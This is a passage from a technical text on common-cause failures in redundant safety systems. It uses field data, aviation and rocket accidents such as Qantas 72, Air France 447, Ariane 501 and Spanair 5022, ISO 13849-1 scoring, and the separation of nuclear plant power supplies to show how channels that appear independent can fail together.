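The nuclear industry has done the most to collect records of real common-cause failures. Its International Common Cause Data Exchange began in 1994 and gathers reports from nine countries. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate published a collection of about 200 events involving safety and relief valves in boiling water reactors. The oil and gas industry had little data of its own and mostly relied on expert judgement and nuclear figures.

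To fill that gap, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities, covering three to four years at each. Working with staff from each site, they picked out dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. They then counted how many of these shared a cause with another failure found at about the same time.

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Failures in common-cause events | Beta suggested by Hauge and colleagues | Beta in the 2013 industry handbook |
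|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Level, pressure, temperature and flow transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

The suggested values are two to four times those designers had been using. For sensors, the average of 15% is also above the maximum value the IEC 61508 checklist can give.

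The level transmitters, which do the same job as the tank's sensors, show how uncertain the estimates are. Among 346 transmitters, the team found 54 dangerous undetected failures, of which 13 belonged to three common-cause events. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. A second formula counts each event as only a double failure and gives 13%. A third accounts for how many transmitters each event could have affected and gives 18%, but the team had to guess those numbers. Nine of the 13 failures came from one event, in which a site had chosen a measuring principle that did not suit its vessels. Without that event, the first formula would have given about 9%.

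Differences between sites were even larger. For shutdown valves, which had the most data, the estimates ranged from 5% at one facility to 40% at another. At one facility, every dangerous undetected fire damper failure was part of a common-cause event, while some facilities had no common-cause events for certain equipment.

The figures could be too high or too low for a particular pair of channels. The team counted two failures as a common-cause event even if the components belonged to different safety functions, which tends to raise the estimate. But it left out repeated failures from the same cause if they occurred in different tests, and the sites had not recognised many of the multiple failures as related. The results don't cover logic units or the correlated errors of AI models. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated its beta values using a much larger set of field data.

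This uncertainty can change whether a design meets its target. With a beta of 5%, the one-out-of-two trip misses 0.00059 of demands, which falls within SIL 3, but with a beta of 15% it misses about 0.0016, which is only SIL 2. The boundary between the two levels is at a beta of just over 9%, well within the measured range. A designer should therefore calculate the result with both a low and a high beta, and not rely on a claim that holds only for the low one.

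### When the channels disagree

Counting votes works when each channel gives a yes or a no. But two gauges that measure a level continuously will rarely agree exactly, so the designer has to set how large a difference counts as a disagreement and how long it must last. If these limits are too tight, ordinary variation will look like a fault, and if they are too loose, a false reading can affect the system before anything rejects it.

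A system can respond to a disagreement between channels by stopping. This needs only two channels, because the system does not have to know which reading is wrong. It is suitable where stopping is safe, as it usually is when a tank is being filled.

Systems that have to keep running can still use this method if they have spare pairs. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the Airbus A330 does this. Each flight control computer has two channels that make the same calculation with separate processors and power supplies. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer stops performing the affected task and another computer takes over. This catches errors in the calculation, but both channels can reach the same wrong answer if they receive the same wrong data.

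With three readings, the system can take the middle value. If three gauges on the tank read 15.02, 15.05 and 3.00 metres, the middle value is 15.02 metres, while the average is about 11. As long as only one reading is wrong, the middle value always lies within the range of the two good ones, however large the error. The system doesn't have to identify the faulty gauge or wait to see whether the error lasts. The method fails when two readings are wrong in the same direction. If two gauges are stuck near 3 metres, the middle value is also near 3 metres.

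The system can also exclude a sensor whose reading stays too far from the others. This keeps a faulty sensor out of later votes but leaves only two channels, which cannot resolve a disagreement by majority. On the A330, the computers rejected a unit's data for the rest of the flight if one of its readings differed too much from the middle value for more than a set time. They did not warn the pilots of the rejection. Excluding the outlier is safe when sensors are likely to fail one at a time and someone finds out that a channel has been excluded.

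### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. According to the ATSB, one of the three air data units had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, which gave the angle of attack as 50.6 degrees when it was about 2.

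For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values. Airbus had avoided this for angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left side of the nose, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left sensor even if it was the most accurate. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with sensor 3 as a check, and handled false values in four steps:

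1. They compared all three readings with the middle value 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they ignored the current readings and kept using the last valid angle for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any sensor's reading stayed too far from the middle value for more than 1 second, they rejected the unit supplying it for the rest of the flight.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took a new average of sensors 1 and 2 and used it without comparing it with the middle value or limiting how fast it could change.

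A single spike did no harm because it was over before step 4, and step 3 removed any lasting fault. The problem was a spike that lasted less than a second, followed by another that was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The computer then averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and acted as if the angle of attack were 26 degrees. It moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

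Having several computers did not prevent a second dive. After the first dive, the computer controlling the elevators detected a mismatch between its two channels, which had sampled the spikes at slightly different times. Another computer took over, but it used the same algorithm, and more spikes caused the second dive. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels of each computer. This protected against coding mistakes, but the flaw was in the specification that both teams had worked from.

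A middle-value rule would have ignored these spikes, since the other two units were working correctly. It may not have been safer overall, though, because Airbus had a real reason to worry about the two sensors on the right. The existing algorithm was also very reliable in practice, and the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had caused a dive. Airbus changed how the computers monitored and filtered five measurements, including angle of attack, and the ATSB reports that the interim version was on all of the operator's A330s by November 2009. The flaw is a reason to test similar filters with faults that return at the moment a delay or hold period ends.

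The ATSB report describes a second way the algorithm could fail, which Airbus had identified while developing the aircraft. If two sensors gave similar wrong readings at the same time, the computers would reject the correct one. Airbus considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent can easily give a probability that low, but with a beta factor of 5%, one sensor failure in 20 would coincide with another.

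### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors failed together on an Airbus A320, a smaller aircraft with different flight control software. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems on a flight from Perpignan in southern France. The aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)*, in 2010.

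*Hands across the sea*, by two of the agency's investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), explains how the sensors failed. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the freshly painted fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three and froze during the cruise. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to BEA findings reproduced by Albright, an aviation writer. Both readings were consistent with normal cruising flight. Because the sensors froze at about the same time and at almost the same angle, the aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew.

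The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that its computers would prevent a stall. Airbus's manual for customer acceptance flights, which test crews perform, specifies 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 4,000 feet. With two sensors stuck at a cruise angle, the cockpit displays showed minimum speeds that were too low. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning at about the right angle, but the two stuck sensors in effect outvoted it, so the stall protection did not work.

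The captain responded to the warning by adding power and lowering the nose. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position, and the crew lost control as the engines reached full thrust. The flight recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning. The BEA attributed the accident to both the blocked sensors and the improvised low-altitude test, so a better voting rule would have removed only one of the causes.

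Comparing the sensors with a different kind of measurement did reveal the fault, which comparing them with each other could not. The aircraft estimated its weight both from the angle of attack and from its takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made the two estimates disagree, and a message to check the weight appeared for the crew, but nobody noticed it.

In November 2014, a similar failure on an Airbus A321 made the protection act when it should not have. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, two sensors were stuck at an angle of 4.5 degrees, just above the 4.2 degrees at which the protection became active at that speed, so the computers lowered the nose. When the working sensor's reading began to differ, the flight computer rejected that reading because it was programmed to treat two similar values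 as correct. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* adds that after about a minute the crew could fly level, but only by holding the sidestick two-thirds of the way back.

### Handing the decision to a person

When the voting rule cannot resolve a disagreement between channels, a person sometimes can by using information outside the vote. A tank operator can send someone to measure the level by hand. Pilots can compare a doubtful airspeed reading with the aircraft's attitude and engine power.

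The BEA describes a Boeing 737 crew whose two displays differed by 2,000 feet in altitude and 30 to 40 knots in airspeed at cruising height. The crew worked through the checklists for disagreeing instruments, correctly identified the right-hand display as wrong, and checked that the speed on the left was consistent with other information. They had time to do this, and the alerts showed which measurements disagreed.

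In another case, which the ATSB investigated, blocked drain holes in the airspeed probes led to errors in all three airspeed systems at various times during takeoff and climb. The aircraft's systems detected the errors and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust. They also generated an alert that would have prompted the crew to compare the three airspeeds, but other alerts initially pushed it off the screen. The pilots did not notice that the airspeeds were wrong, but they landed safely.

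People can make the same mistake as the voting rule. During the 2014 A321 incident, technicians on the ground suggested that the crew look up the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switch off unit 3, which had the only working sensor. The crew switched it off, saw no change and turned it back on. About 20 minutes later, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew then switched off unit 2, which put the flight controls into a mode without the unwanted protection.

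In 2012, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, ordered airlines to add an emergency pilot procedure to the A320 family's flight manual as a temporary remedy for blocked angle-of-attack sensors. EASA later required airlines to remove one type of sensor from service sooner, and allowed them to drop the procedure for certain combinations of sensors and flight computers.

Handing over to a person is safe only if that person has enough time, can clearly see which readings disagree, and has another source of information to check them against. If a wrong reading could cause harm within seconds, the system has to take a safe action on its own first. At the tank, it can stop the delivery, and the operator can find out afterwards which gauge was wrong.

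## Keeping sensors and signal paths separate

Common-cause failures limit the reliability of a system however many channels it has, so the designer has to find out what the channels share. This may be a part that appears on a drawing, such as a relay, but it may also be a program, a calibration record, or a weakness in every copy of a sensor.

### Tracing each channel back to its source

The designer traces each channel back from the point where the outputs meet to the physical quantity it measures and, for each channel, lists everything along the way: the logic and its software, the converter that turns a voltage into a number, the cables and connectors, any relays, the sensor, its mounting, and the reference used to calibrate it. Anything on more than one list is shared. Wiring diagrams are a good start, but they rarely show that two cables run through the same duct or that a technician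 set both sensors with the same faulty instrument, so someone also has to walk the cable route and read the maintenance records.

Suppose the fuel tank's automatic trip has two channels, one with a float and one with a radar sensor. The trace might look like this:

| Stage | Float channel | Radar channel | Shared? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Height of the fuel | Height of the fuel | Yes | Accept, because height is what matters |
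| Mounting | North roof fitting | South roof fitting | No | None needed |
| Cable | Duct 4, junction box 2 | Duct 6, junction box 2 | Junction box | Move one cable to another box |
| Input converter | Card 1 | Card 2 | No, but same model | Use a simple relay input for the float |
| Logic | Program, version 3.1 | Program, version 3.1 | Program | Replace the float's program with hard-wired logic |
| Calibration | Tank drawing, issue C | Tank drawing, issue C | Drawing | Measure the tank again for one channel |

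Tracing these channels shows that both depend on the same junction box, program and drawing, and an error or failure in any one of them could disable both channels, even though they look well separated when viewed from the tank roof.

Some sharing has to stay, and the designer then has to justify it. A good justification is that the shared part fails towards the safe state, or that its failure is obvious at once. Otherwise its failure probability has to go into the calculation. If each channel misses a demand with probability p, and a shared part disables both with probability s, a one-out-of-two system misses roughly:

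P(miss) ≈ s + p²

If each of two independent channels has a probability p = 0.01 of missing a signal, and a part they share has a probability s = 0.001 of failing, the probability that the system misses the signal is 0.0011. The shared part fails a tenth as often as either channel, yet it causes about nine in ten of the system's misses.

Designers also need to trace how the channels are compared. Suppose two processors each receive both sensor readings, but only one checks that the readings agree. A fault in that processor could corrupt a reading and also cause the check to pass falsely. The system is safer if both processors compare the readings and it continues only when both find agreement.

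The designer should also trace forwards from each shared part to everything else it serves. A relay in a safety channel may also switch a fan or a heater, and the first sign that the relay is failing may be a problem with the fan or heater that nobody connects with safety.

### Separation, isolation and diversity

Physical separation protects against damage in one place, such as a fire, a leak or a crushed cable. IFA (2017), a guide to machine controls from the German Social Accident Insurance's occupational safety institute, gives separate wiring, separate piping and separate shielding for each signal path as examples. On a circuit board, separation means leaving enough distance between conductors, both through the air and along the board's surface.

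An optocoupler can isolate channels electrically by turning a signal into light and back into a voltage, so the signal crosses a gap that current cannot. A relay also isolates circuits, because the coil that moves its contacts has no electrical connection to them. But isolated circuits can still depend on the same moving part. If one relay has contacts for four circuits, a jammed mechanism can affect all four.

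Neither measure protects against a weakness that both channels share. That requires diversity, such as IFA's example of pairing a programmable channel with a hard-wired one. IFA also counts using components from different manufacturers as diversity, but this is a weaker form if both products work the same way. For example, two makes of float can both stick in the same waxy deposit. A radar sensor has no float to stick, although foam on the fuel may weaken its echo. Designers can look for shared weaknesses by checking how each thing that could disable the first sensor would affect the second.

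Diversity has costs. The site needs two sets of spare parts and two maintenance procedures, and different sensors disagree more often for harmless reasons.

### Air France 447 and Ariane 501

Two accidents show that identical channels can fail together even when they are well separated. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. It measured airspeed with three pitot probes, which are forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The probes had separate positions, heaters and data paths, but they were all the same model, and ice crystals blocked all three at about the same time.

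The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a flight control mode without the normal stall protection. Valid speeds returned within about a minute, but by then the pilot flying had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was climbing towards a stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's investigation attributed the accident to the crew's responses as well as the blocked probes, so better probes would have prevented the loss of valid speeds but would not have made such a loss easier for a crew to handle.

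Later in 2009, EASA ordered airlines to remove that model from A330s and A340s and to fit another manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions. This improved resistance to ice and added some diversity, but every pitot probe still needs an open tube to work. Airbus also offers a backup display that shows a safe speed range calculated from the angle of attack, which does not depend on the pitot probes.

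Ariane 501, the uncrewed first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's motion and orientation. One was active, and the other ran as a backup with identical hardware and software. The software came from Ariane 4 and included a pre-launch alignment routine that kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, although it had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

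The failure took only a few steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a value in the alignment routine grew larger than its programmers had allowed for.
2. The program tried to convert this value to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767, and the conversion failed.
3. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later.
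4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after ignition.

The specification required the units to shut down. This is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup can take over. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, criticised the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory before launch, although one such test would probably have exposed the fault in both.

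Different software in the backup might have saved the rocket, but only if its programmers had not made the same assumption about horizontal speed. Turning off the unneeded routine at lift-off would have been simpler and more certain to work.

### The ISO 13849-1 scoring list

Machine builders can check their defences against common-cause failures with a scoring list in ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The standard applies to functions needed more than once a year, so it suits a guard door on a packaging machine better than an overfill trip. The list has eight measures, each worth a fixed number of points, and a design needs at least 65 out of 100.

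IFA stresses that each measure earns all its points or none, so a partly separated cable route scores zero. A design can also claim full points for a measure against a problem that cannot occur in it. The pass mark applies to two-channel systems and to single channels with a separate test circuit.

In this example, a guard door has two switches, either of which stops the machine when the door opens. The first design below uses identical switches with their cables in one duct. The second uses different kinds of switch with separate cables, but its designer has not dealt with electrical interference.

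| Measure | Points available | Identical switches, one duct | Different switches, separate ducts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Protection against excess voltage, pressure, current or temperature | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Analysis of failure modes, used in the design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
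| Training in common-cause failures | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Protection against heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** | **75** |

Both designs pass. The first has neither separation nor diversity, and reaches 65 only because it meets every other item on the list. If its designers had skipped the training, it would score 60 and fail. The second has no defence against interference that could affect both switches, although other standards would normally require one.

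A pass allows the designer to use the standard's simplified calculation, which assumes a beta factor of 2%, but it does not mean that the channels are separate. IFA describes the method as a compromise with an empirical justification but not a scientific one. The 2% is far below the 15% that Hauge and colleagues suggested for sensors on Norwegian oil and gas facilities. Those sensors work in harsher conditions and go longer between demands, so 2% may still be right for machines, but the difference is a reason not to assume 2% for other equipment.

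The list also gives little weight to software. IFA names programming errors in identical software as a source of common-cause failure, but a design that runs the same program in both channels loses only the 20 points for diversity. Separate requirements in the standard cover software faults, and the designer must meet them whatever the score.

A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1 came out in 2023. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers should now usually assess common causes of failure for each subsystem, such as the sensors or the logic, because the right measures may differ between them. They also have to document the assessment and consider foreseeable misuse. The standard's software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Until 15 May 2027, manufacturers can still use the 2015 edition to show that they comply with EU law, according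 to IBF Solutions, a supplier of machine safety software.

The new edition adds a second points list, for electromagnetic interference, as an alternative to immunity tests in some cases. It has 23 measures worth 10 to 30 points each, and a two-channel system needs 280 points. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery*, objects that no peer-reviewed publications or trial data support this method. Both lists help designers find measures they have overlooked, but they still need the trace, because they couldn't tell from either score that two channels depend on the same relay.

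### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 bound for Gran Canaria taxied to the runway at Madrid and then turned back. A probe that measures the temperature of the oncoming air was reading 104°C on a day of about 30°C (Lacagnina, 2012, *Lift Deficit*). Technicians found that the probe's heater, which prevents icing in flight and should be off on the ground, was on.

The airline's list of equipment that could be out of service allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater if no icing was forecast. The technicians therefore pulled circuit breaker Z-29 to cut the heater's power. Another aircraft was available, but the captain stayed with this one. The cabin was hot and the flight was more than an hour late.

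After restarting the engines, the pilots worked through a checklist whose last item was the flaps and slats. The captain interrupted before they reached it and told the first officer to ask for permission to taxi. They could have noticed the omission during later checks, but in the final one the first officer read out a flap setting of 11 degrees although the flaps were retracted, probably because he saw what he was used to seeing. The takeoff warning should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but the cockpit recording does not contain it.

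With its flaps and slats retracted, the aircraft had a stalling speed of 160 knots. That speed would have been 123 knots with the flaps at 11 degrees and the slats partly extended, according to CIAIAC. The crew began to raise the nose at 157 knots. The stall warning sounded almost as soon as the wheels left the ground. The aircraft climbed to about 40 feet, rolled to the right and crashed beside the runway. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died and the other 18 were seriously injured.

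### What the relay controlled

The takeoff warning works only on the ground, because pilots routinely use high power with the flaps retracted in flight. It therefore needs a signal showing whether the aircraft has taken off. On the MD-82, the aircraft's weight compresses the nose gear and closes electrical switches, which send current through two groups of relays. One relay in the left group, R2-5, supplied the takeoff warning and also switched three other circuits.

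| Section of relay R2-5 | Circuit | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Message about the fans that cool the radio equipment | 12 volts DC |
| B | Takeoff warning | 17.3 volts DC |
| C | Temperature-probe heater | 115 volts AC |
| D | Link between the left and right electrical systems | 28 volts DC |

The four circuits had separate contacts, but one coil and one pivoting armature moved them all. If the armature stayed in the "air" position on the ground, section C would turn on the heater and section B would switch off the warning. The warning's own electronics could not detect this as a fault, because the warning is supposed to be silent in flight. The cockpit had no light to show that the warning was off.

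A single relay of this kind also could not fail safely for both the heater and the warning. Current held it in the "ground" position, and a spring returned it to "air" when the current stopped. This was reasonable for the heater, since a loss of current left the probe protected from ice, but it was unsafe for the warning.

The aircraft already had a second source for the same signal, because the right group of relays had its own switch on the nose gear. The stall warning used both groups, with a light to show when they differed, but the takeoff warning used only the left group. A designer could have let either group turn on the takeoff warning, though this would have caused some false alarms if one group wrongly indicated "ground" during a climb. Comparing the two groups and lighting a lamp when they differed would have avoided those false alarms.

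### The evidence for and against the relay

In October 2008, the NTSB tested the idea on an MD-88, a similar aircraft, at Washington's Reagan airport. The takeoff warning worked normally with only the heater's breaker open, but disconnecting the relay silenced it.

| Condition in the test | Probe temperature | Takeoff warning | Other signs in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay R2-5 disconnected | Rose | Silent | None |
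| Relay R2-5 disconnected, heater breaker open | Did not rise | Silent | None |
| Whole left group without power | Rose | Silent | Stall-system fault, cooling fan off, left engine idling 15% faster, automatic-landing light on |

The service history also suggested that the relay was at fault. Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer, had 103 reports of probe-heating problems from 2000 to 2008. CIAIAC's analysis excludes 13 that did not involve a high temperature and attributes 72 of the remaining 90 to R2-5, though its list of findings gives the count as 71 of 103. Airlines' records covered more than 100 aircraft over 15 years and contained 26 cases, and replacing the relay fixed 25 of them.

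These figures are good evidence about the heater, though not conclusive. The fault came and went, so some cases might have ended without a new relay, and nobody tested the relays that the airlines removed. The figures are much weaker evidence about the warning. Lacagnina reports that replacing R2-5 cured 71 cases of overheating, 13 failures of the takeoff warning, and only 4 cases with both faults. Mechanics dealing with a hot probe may not always have tested the warning, so the true overlap could be larger. But the records do not support assuming that a relay that heats the probe will usually silence the warning too.

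Investigators recovered the relay and examined it three times. In June 2009 it became unusually warm and one pair of contacts opened when it should have stayed closed, but that pair did not control the heater or the warning. In October 2010 the electrical anomalies disappeared after they removed wire fragments left from the crash. They then clamped individual contacts to imitate sticking, and the other sections continued to work.

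The third examination, in March 2011, found that the two contacts in the heater circuit had melted together at some point and later separated. This could explain why the probe overheated on only some flights, but not why the warning did not sound, because the earlier test had shown that when one section of the relay stuck, the rest could still move.

If the relay caused both faults, its coil must have failed or lost power. The coil worked in the laboratory, and CIAIAC considered a loss of power unlikely because the engines idled at similar speeds and nobody mentioned a stall-system fault light. This is stronger evidence against a power loss across the whole left group than against one at this relay alone. In the Washington test, disconnecting only R2-5 produced neither a difference in idle speeds nor a fault light, so a bad connection at its coil might have gone unnoticed.

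A fault outside the relay could also have silenced the warning, such as a broken wire between the relay and the warning system or a failed switch on one of the throttles. The fire and impact had destroyed the evidence that could have shown this, and the relay was the only part of the warning system that investigators found intact enough to test. CIAIAC concluded that it could not reliably establish a connection between the hot probe and the silent warning. A reader whose letter the Flight Safety Foundation published was surprised that investigators had not named the relay as the cause. The coincidence is striking, but the laboratory results justify the investigators' caution.

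### A clue that nobody could read

The flight data recorder showed that the probe had overheated on the ground six times in three days. Crews had reported only three of these. Air flowing over the probe cooled it as the aircraft taxied faster, which made the fault harder to notice. Mechanics could not always reproduce it, and none of the episodes happened on the first flight of the day, when Spanair's crews tested the takeoff warning.

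Even a crew that noticed the temperature had little reason to suspect a problem with the warning. Boeing's troubleshooting instructions covered a heater that failed to work in flight, but not one that stayed on when the aircraft was on the ground. The connection through R2-5 appeared in wiring diagrams and in separate chapters of the maintenance manual, which the technicians at Madrid did not consult. They wanted to dispatch the aircraft, and pulling the breaker was enough to do that. If the relay was stuck, pulling the breaker also removed the only symptom visible in the cockpit (second row of the table above).

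People can miss a common cause even when it produces several symptoms. In June 2007, an MD-83 with 146 people on board took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and no takeoff warning. According to CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009), the breaker for the whole left group of relays was open, apparently since mechanics had checked the aircraft's lights the night before. The pilots saw several fault indications before both of that day's flights and tried to reset the systems, but did not look for a common cause. The aircraft rolled about 60 degrees each way before it gained enough speed, and nobody was hurt.

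A crew had turned back with the same indications the previous day, and mechanics had found the same breaker open. A list of everything the left group supplied, filed under the symptoms of losing that group, would have helped in both cases. The forward trace produces this list, which the people who will maintain the system should have.

### What CIAIAC recommended

CIAIAC criticised the design without settling the cause. It pointed out that a simple fault could disable the takeoff warning without the crew knowing, as the crashes at Detroit in 1987 and Dallas in 1988 had already shown. It also found the "non-essential" classification inconsistent with the ban on flying with a broken warning, because the classification meant designers did not have to provide a second channel or a failure light.

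The main design recommendations went to the FAA and EASA:

- Review takeoff warnings on older aircraft, so that they meet the requirements for essential systems.
- Change the certification rules for large aircraft so that no single failure can disable the warning, or so that the crew receives a clear alert when it fails.
- Require Boeing to study the reliability, service life and failure modes of relays in the R2-5 position, and to set up a maintenance programme for them.

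CIAIAC also asked that, when manufacturers justify the safety of these warnings, EASA take account of the errors pilots actually make. The investigators had little information for the relay study because mechanics replaced such relays when they failed and nobody tracked individual units. If the accident aircraft still had its original relay, that relay had switched about 56,000 times, well short of its rated life of 100,000.

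The second recommendation lets designers choose between redundancy and an alert. An alert is cheaper, and it would have been enough at Madrid if it had appeared before takeoff, since the crew could have stopped and called a technician. It is less useful when people need a signal within seconds of its failure. A second ground signal alone would not have met the redundancy option, because the parts of the MD-82's audio system that produced the takeoff warning all drew power from one of its three supplies. If that supply had failed, the warning would have been silent even with the relays working.

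## Keeping power supplies separate

Channels with separate sensors, cables and logic often still share a power source. Suppose the fuel tank's float and radar channels each have their own converter, which turns mains electricity into 24 volts DC. If both converters plug into one distribution board, a tripped breaker on that board cuts power to both channels. A battery behind each converter would keep the channels running, but a surge on the mains could still damage both converters.

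### How power links channels

A large plant has more stages between the source and the instrument, so there are more places where channels can meet. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) describes the usual arrangement at a nuclear power station. The outside grid or the station's own generator feeds several buses, which are conductors that each supply many circuits. A battery charger converts alternating current from a bus to direct current and keeps a battery full. An inverter converts direct current back to alternating current for the instruments. The charger, battery and inverter together are called an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, because the battery takes over without a gap when the bus loses power.

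The agency found 88 reports of electrical disturbances at nuclear plants between 1994 and mid-2008. Reporting was voluntary, so the reports cannot be used to calculate failure rates, but several involved equipment that seemed to have its own backup.

| What the equipment shared | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weather and substations | Freezing rain cut the main lines of four reactors in turn. Each reactor's backup line came from its neighbour's substation, so all four lost both sources. |
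| A type of component | The same kind of diode failed in the protective relays of two diesel generators, and neither generator was usable for about 16 hours. |
| Maintenance | Five UPSs that powered a control room's information and alarm system failed because of poor maintenance of the batteries for their control logic. |
| A cable duct | Lightning induced false signals in three of six neutron-measuring channels, whose cables ran through one duct near an outside wall, and the reactor shut down. |

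Breakers limit how far a fault spreads, but only if they open in the right order. When a pump short-circuits, the breaker nearest to it should open first, so everything else on the bus keeps power. If a breaker further upstream opens sooner, it disconnects the healthy circuits too.

The way a system connects to earth matters as well. In a three-phase system, three conductors carry voltages that peak in turn, and the voltage between any two of them is √3 times the voltage between one of them and earth. If the system has no effective connection to earth and one conductor touches a grounded part, the other two rise to the full voltage between conductors:

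Voltage to earth on the healthy conductors = √3 × normal voltage ≈ 173% of normal

Components in the medium-voltage systems of Swedish nuclear plants can withstand 173% of their normal voltage. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found it unclear how anyone had verified that the equipment would keep working correctly at that voltage. This matters because a device can survive a surge undamaged and still switch itself off.

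Lightning causes a very short surge, which arresters can divert to earth. A surge from the station's own generator or the grid carries too much energy for that, and extra buses don't protect against it if they all connect to its source. The agency expects such surges to reach 110% to 200% of normal voltage, depending on the plant, but the design standards it reviewed commonly assumed a maximum of about 120%. Under one of these standards, an alarm was generally enough, because high voltage was expected only to shorten the life of components.

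### Ways to separate supplies

Each step in the table below removes one link between two channels.

| Arrangement | What it newly covers | What can still disable both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate breakers on one bus | A short circuit in one channel | Loss of the bus |
| Separate buses with one source | A fault on one bus | Loss of the source, or a surge |
| A charger and battery for each channel | Loss of the source, until the batteries run down | A surge that disables both sets of converters |
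| Converters of different designs | A surge or defect that affects only one design | Fire, flood, or control power that both need |
| Separate rooms, at different heights | Most fires and floods | A repeated maintenance error, or damage across the whole site |

A battery protects against a surge only if the charger stops the surge from passing through. The charger should therefore disconnect, or trip, at a lower voltage than the inverter, so that the inverter keeps running on the battery. If the inverter trips first, the instruments lose power while the battery is still full. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) describes a Spanish plant that set its inverters to trip 10 volts above its chargers. Spain's regulator required another plant, Almaraz, to fit its chargers with a trip that would act before the inverters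 tripped.

Another option is to leave out the inverter. In its 2009 report, the agency rates as the most reliable a chain that runs from the alternating-current network through a charger and battery directly to the equipment, because each additional converter can also fail. This works only for equipment that can run on direct current.

Older plants often used motor-generator sets instead of electronic inverters. In these sets, a motor turns a heavy flywheel and a generator. A momentary surge hardly changes the flywheel's speed, so it cannot pass through to the generator's output. Because these machines need regular maintenance, many plants replaced them with solid-state UPSs, which are easier to maintain but more sensitive to voltage. Powering one channel from each type would give the two channels diverse supplies, but the plant would have to keep maintaining the older machine.

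Separation also has to cover whatever a supply needs to start and run, such as fuel, cooling and control power. In an emergency, an operator may want to use a cross-connection between supplies to feed a dead bus from a live one, but the same connection can carry a fault from one supply to the other. The agency would allow cross-connections only for emergencies, with protection against closing them by accident.

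### Circuits that act when power is lost

Because a power supply will sometimes fail, designers can also make its failure safe. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, such as the tank's fail-safe float switch, loss of current triggers the protective action. Reactor shutdown systems generally work this way, so losing power shuts the reactor down.

When channels vote, the effect of a dead supply depends on how many channels it feeds. Suppose three channels share two batteries, with channels 1 and 2 on battery A and channel 3 on battery B, and any two channels can cause a trip. If battery A fails and the channels are de-energise-to-trip, channels 1 and 2 both cast false votes and stop the plant. If the channels need power to signal a trip, channels 1 and 2 cannot vote, and channel 3 cannot trip the plant alone.

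For that second design, assume that each channel misses 1 demand in 100 for its own reasons, and that each battery is dead on 1 demand in 1,000. The system misses every demand when battery A is dead, so:

P(miss) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0003 = 0.0013

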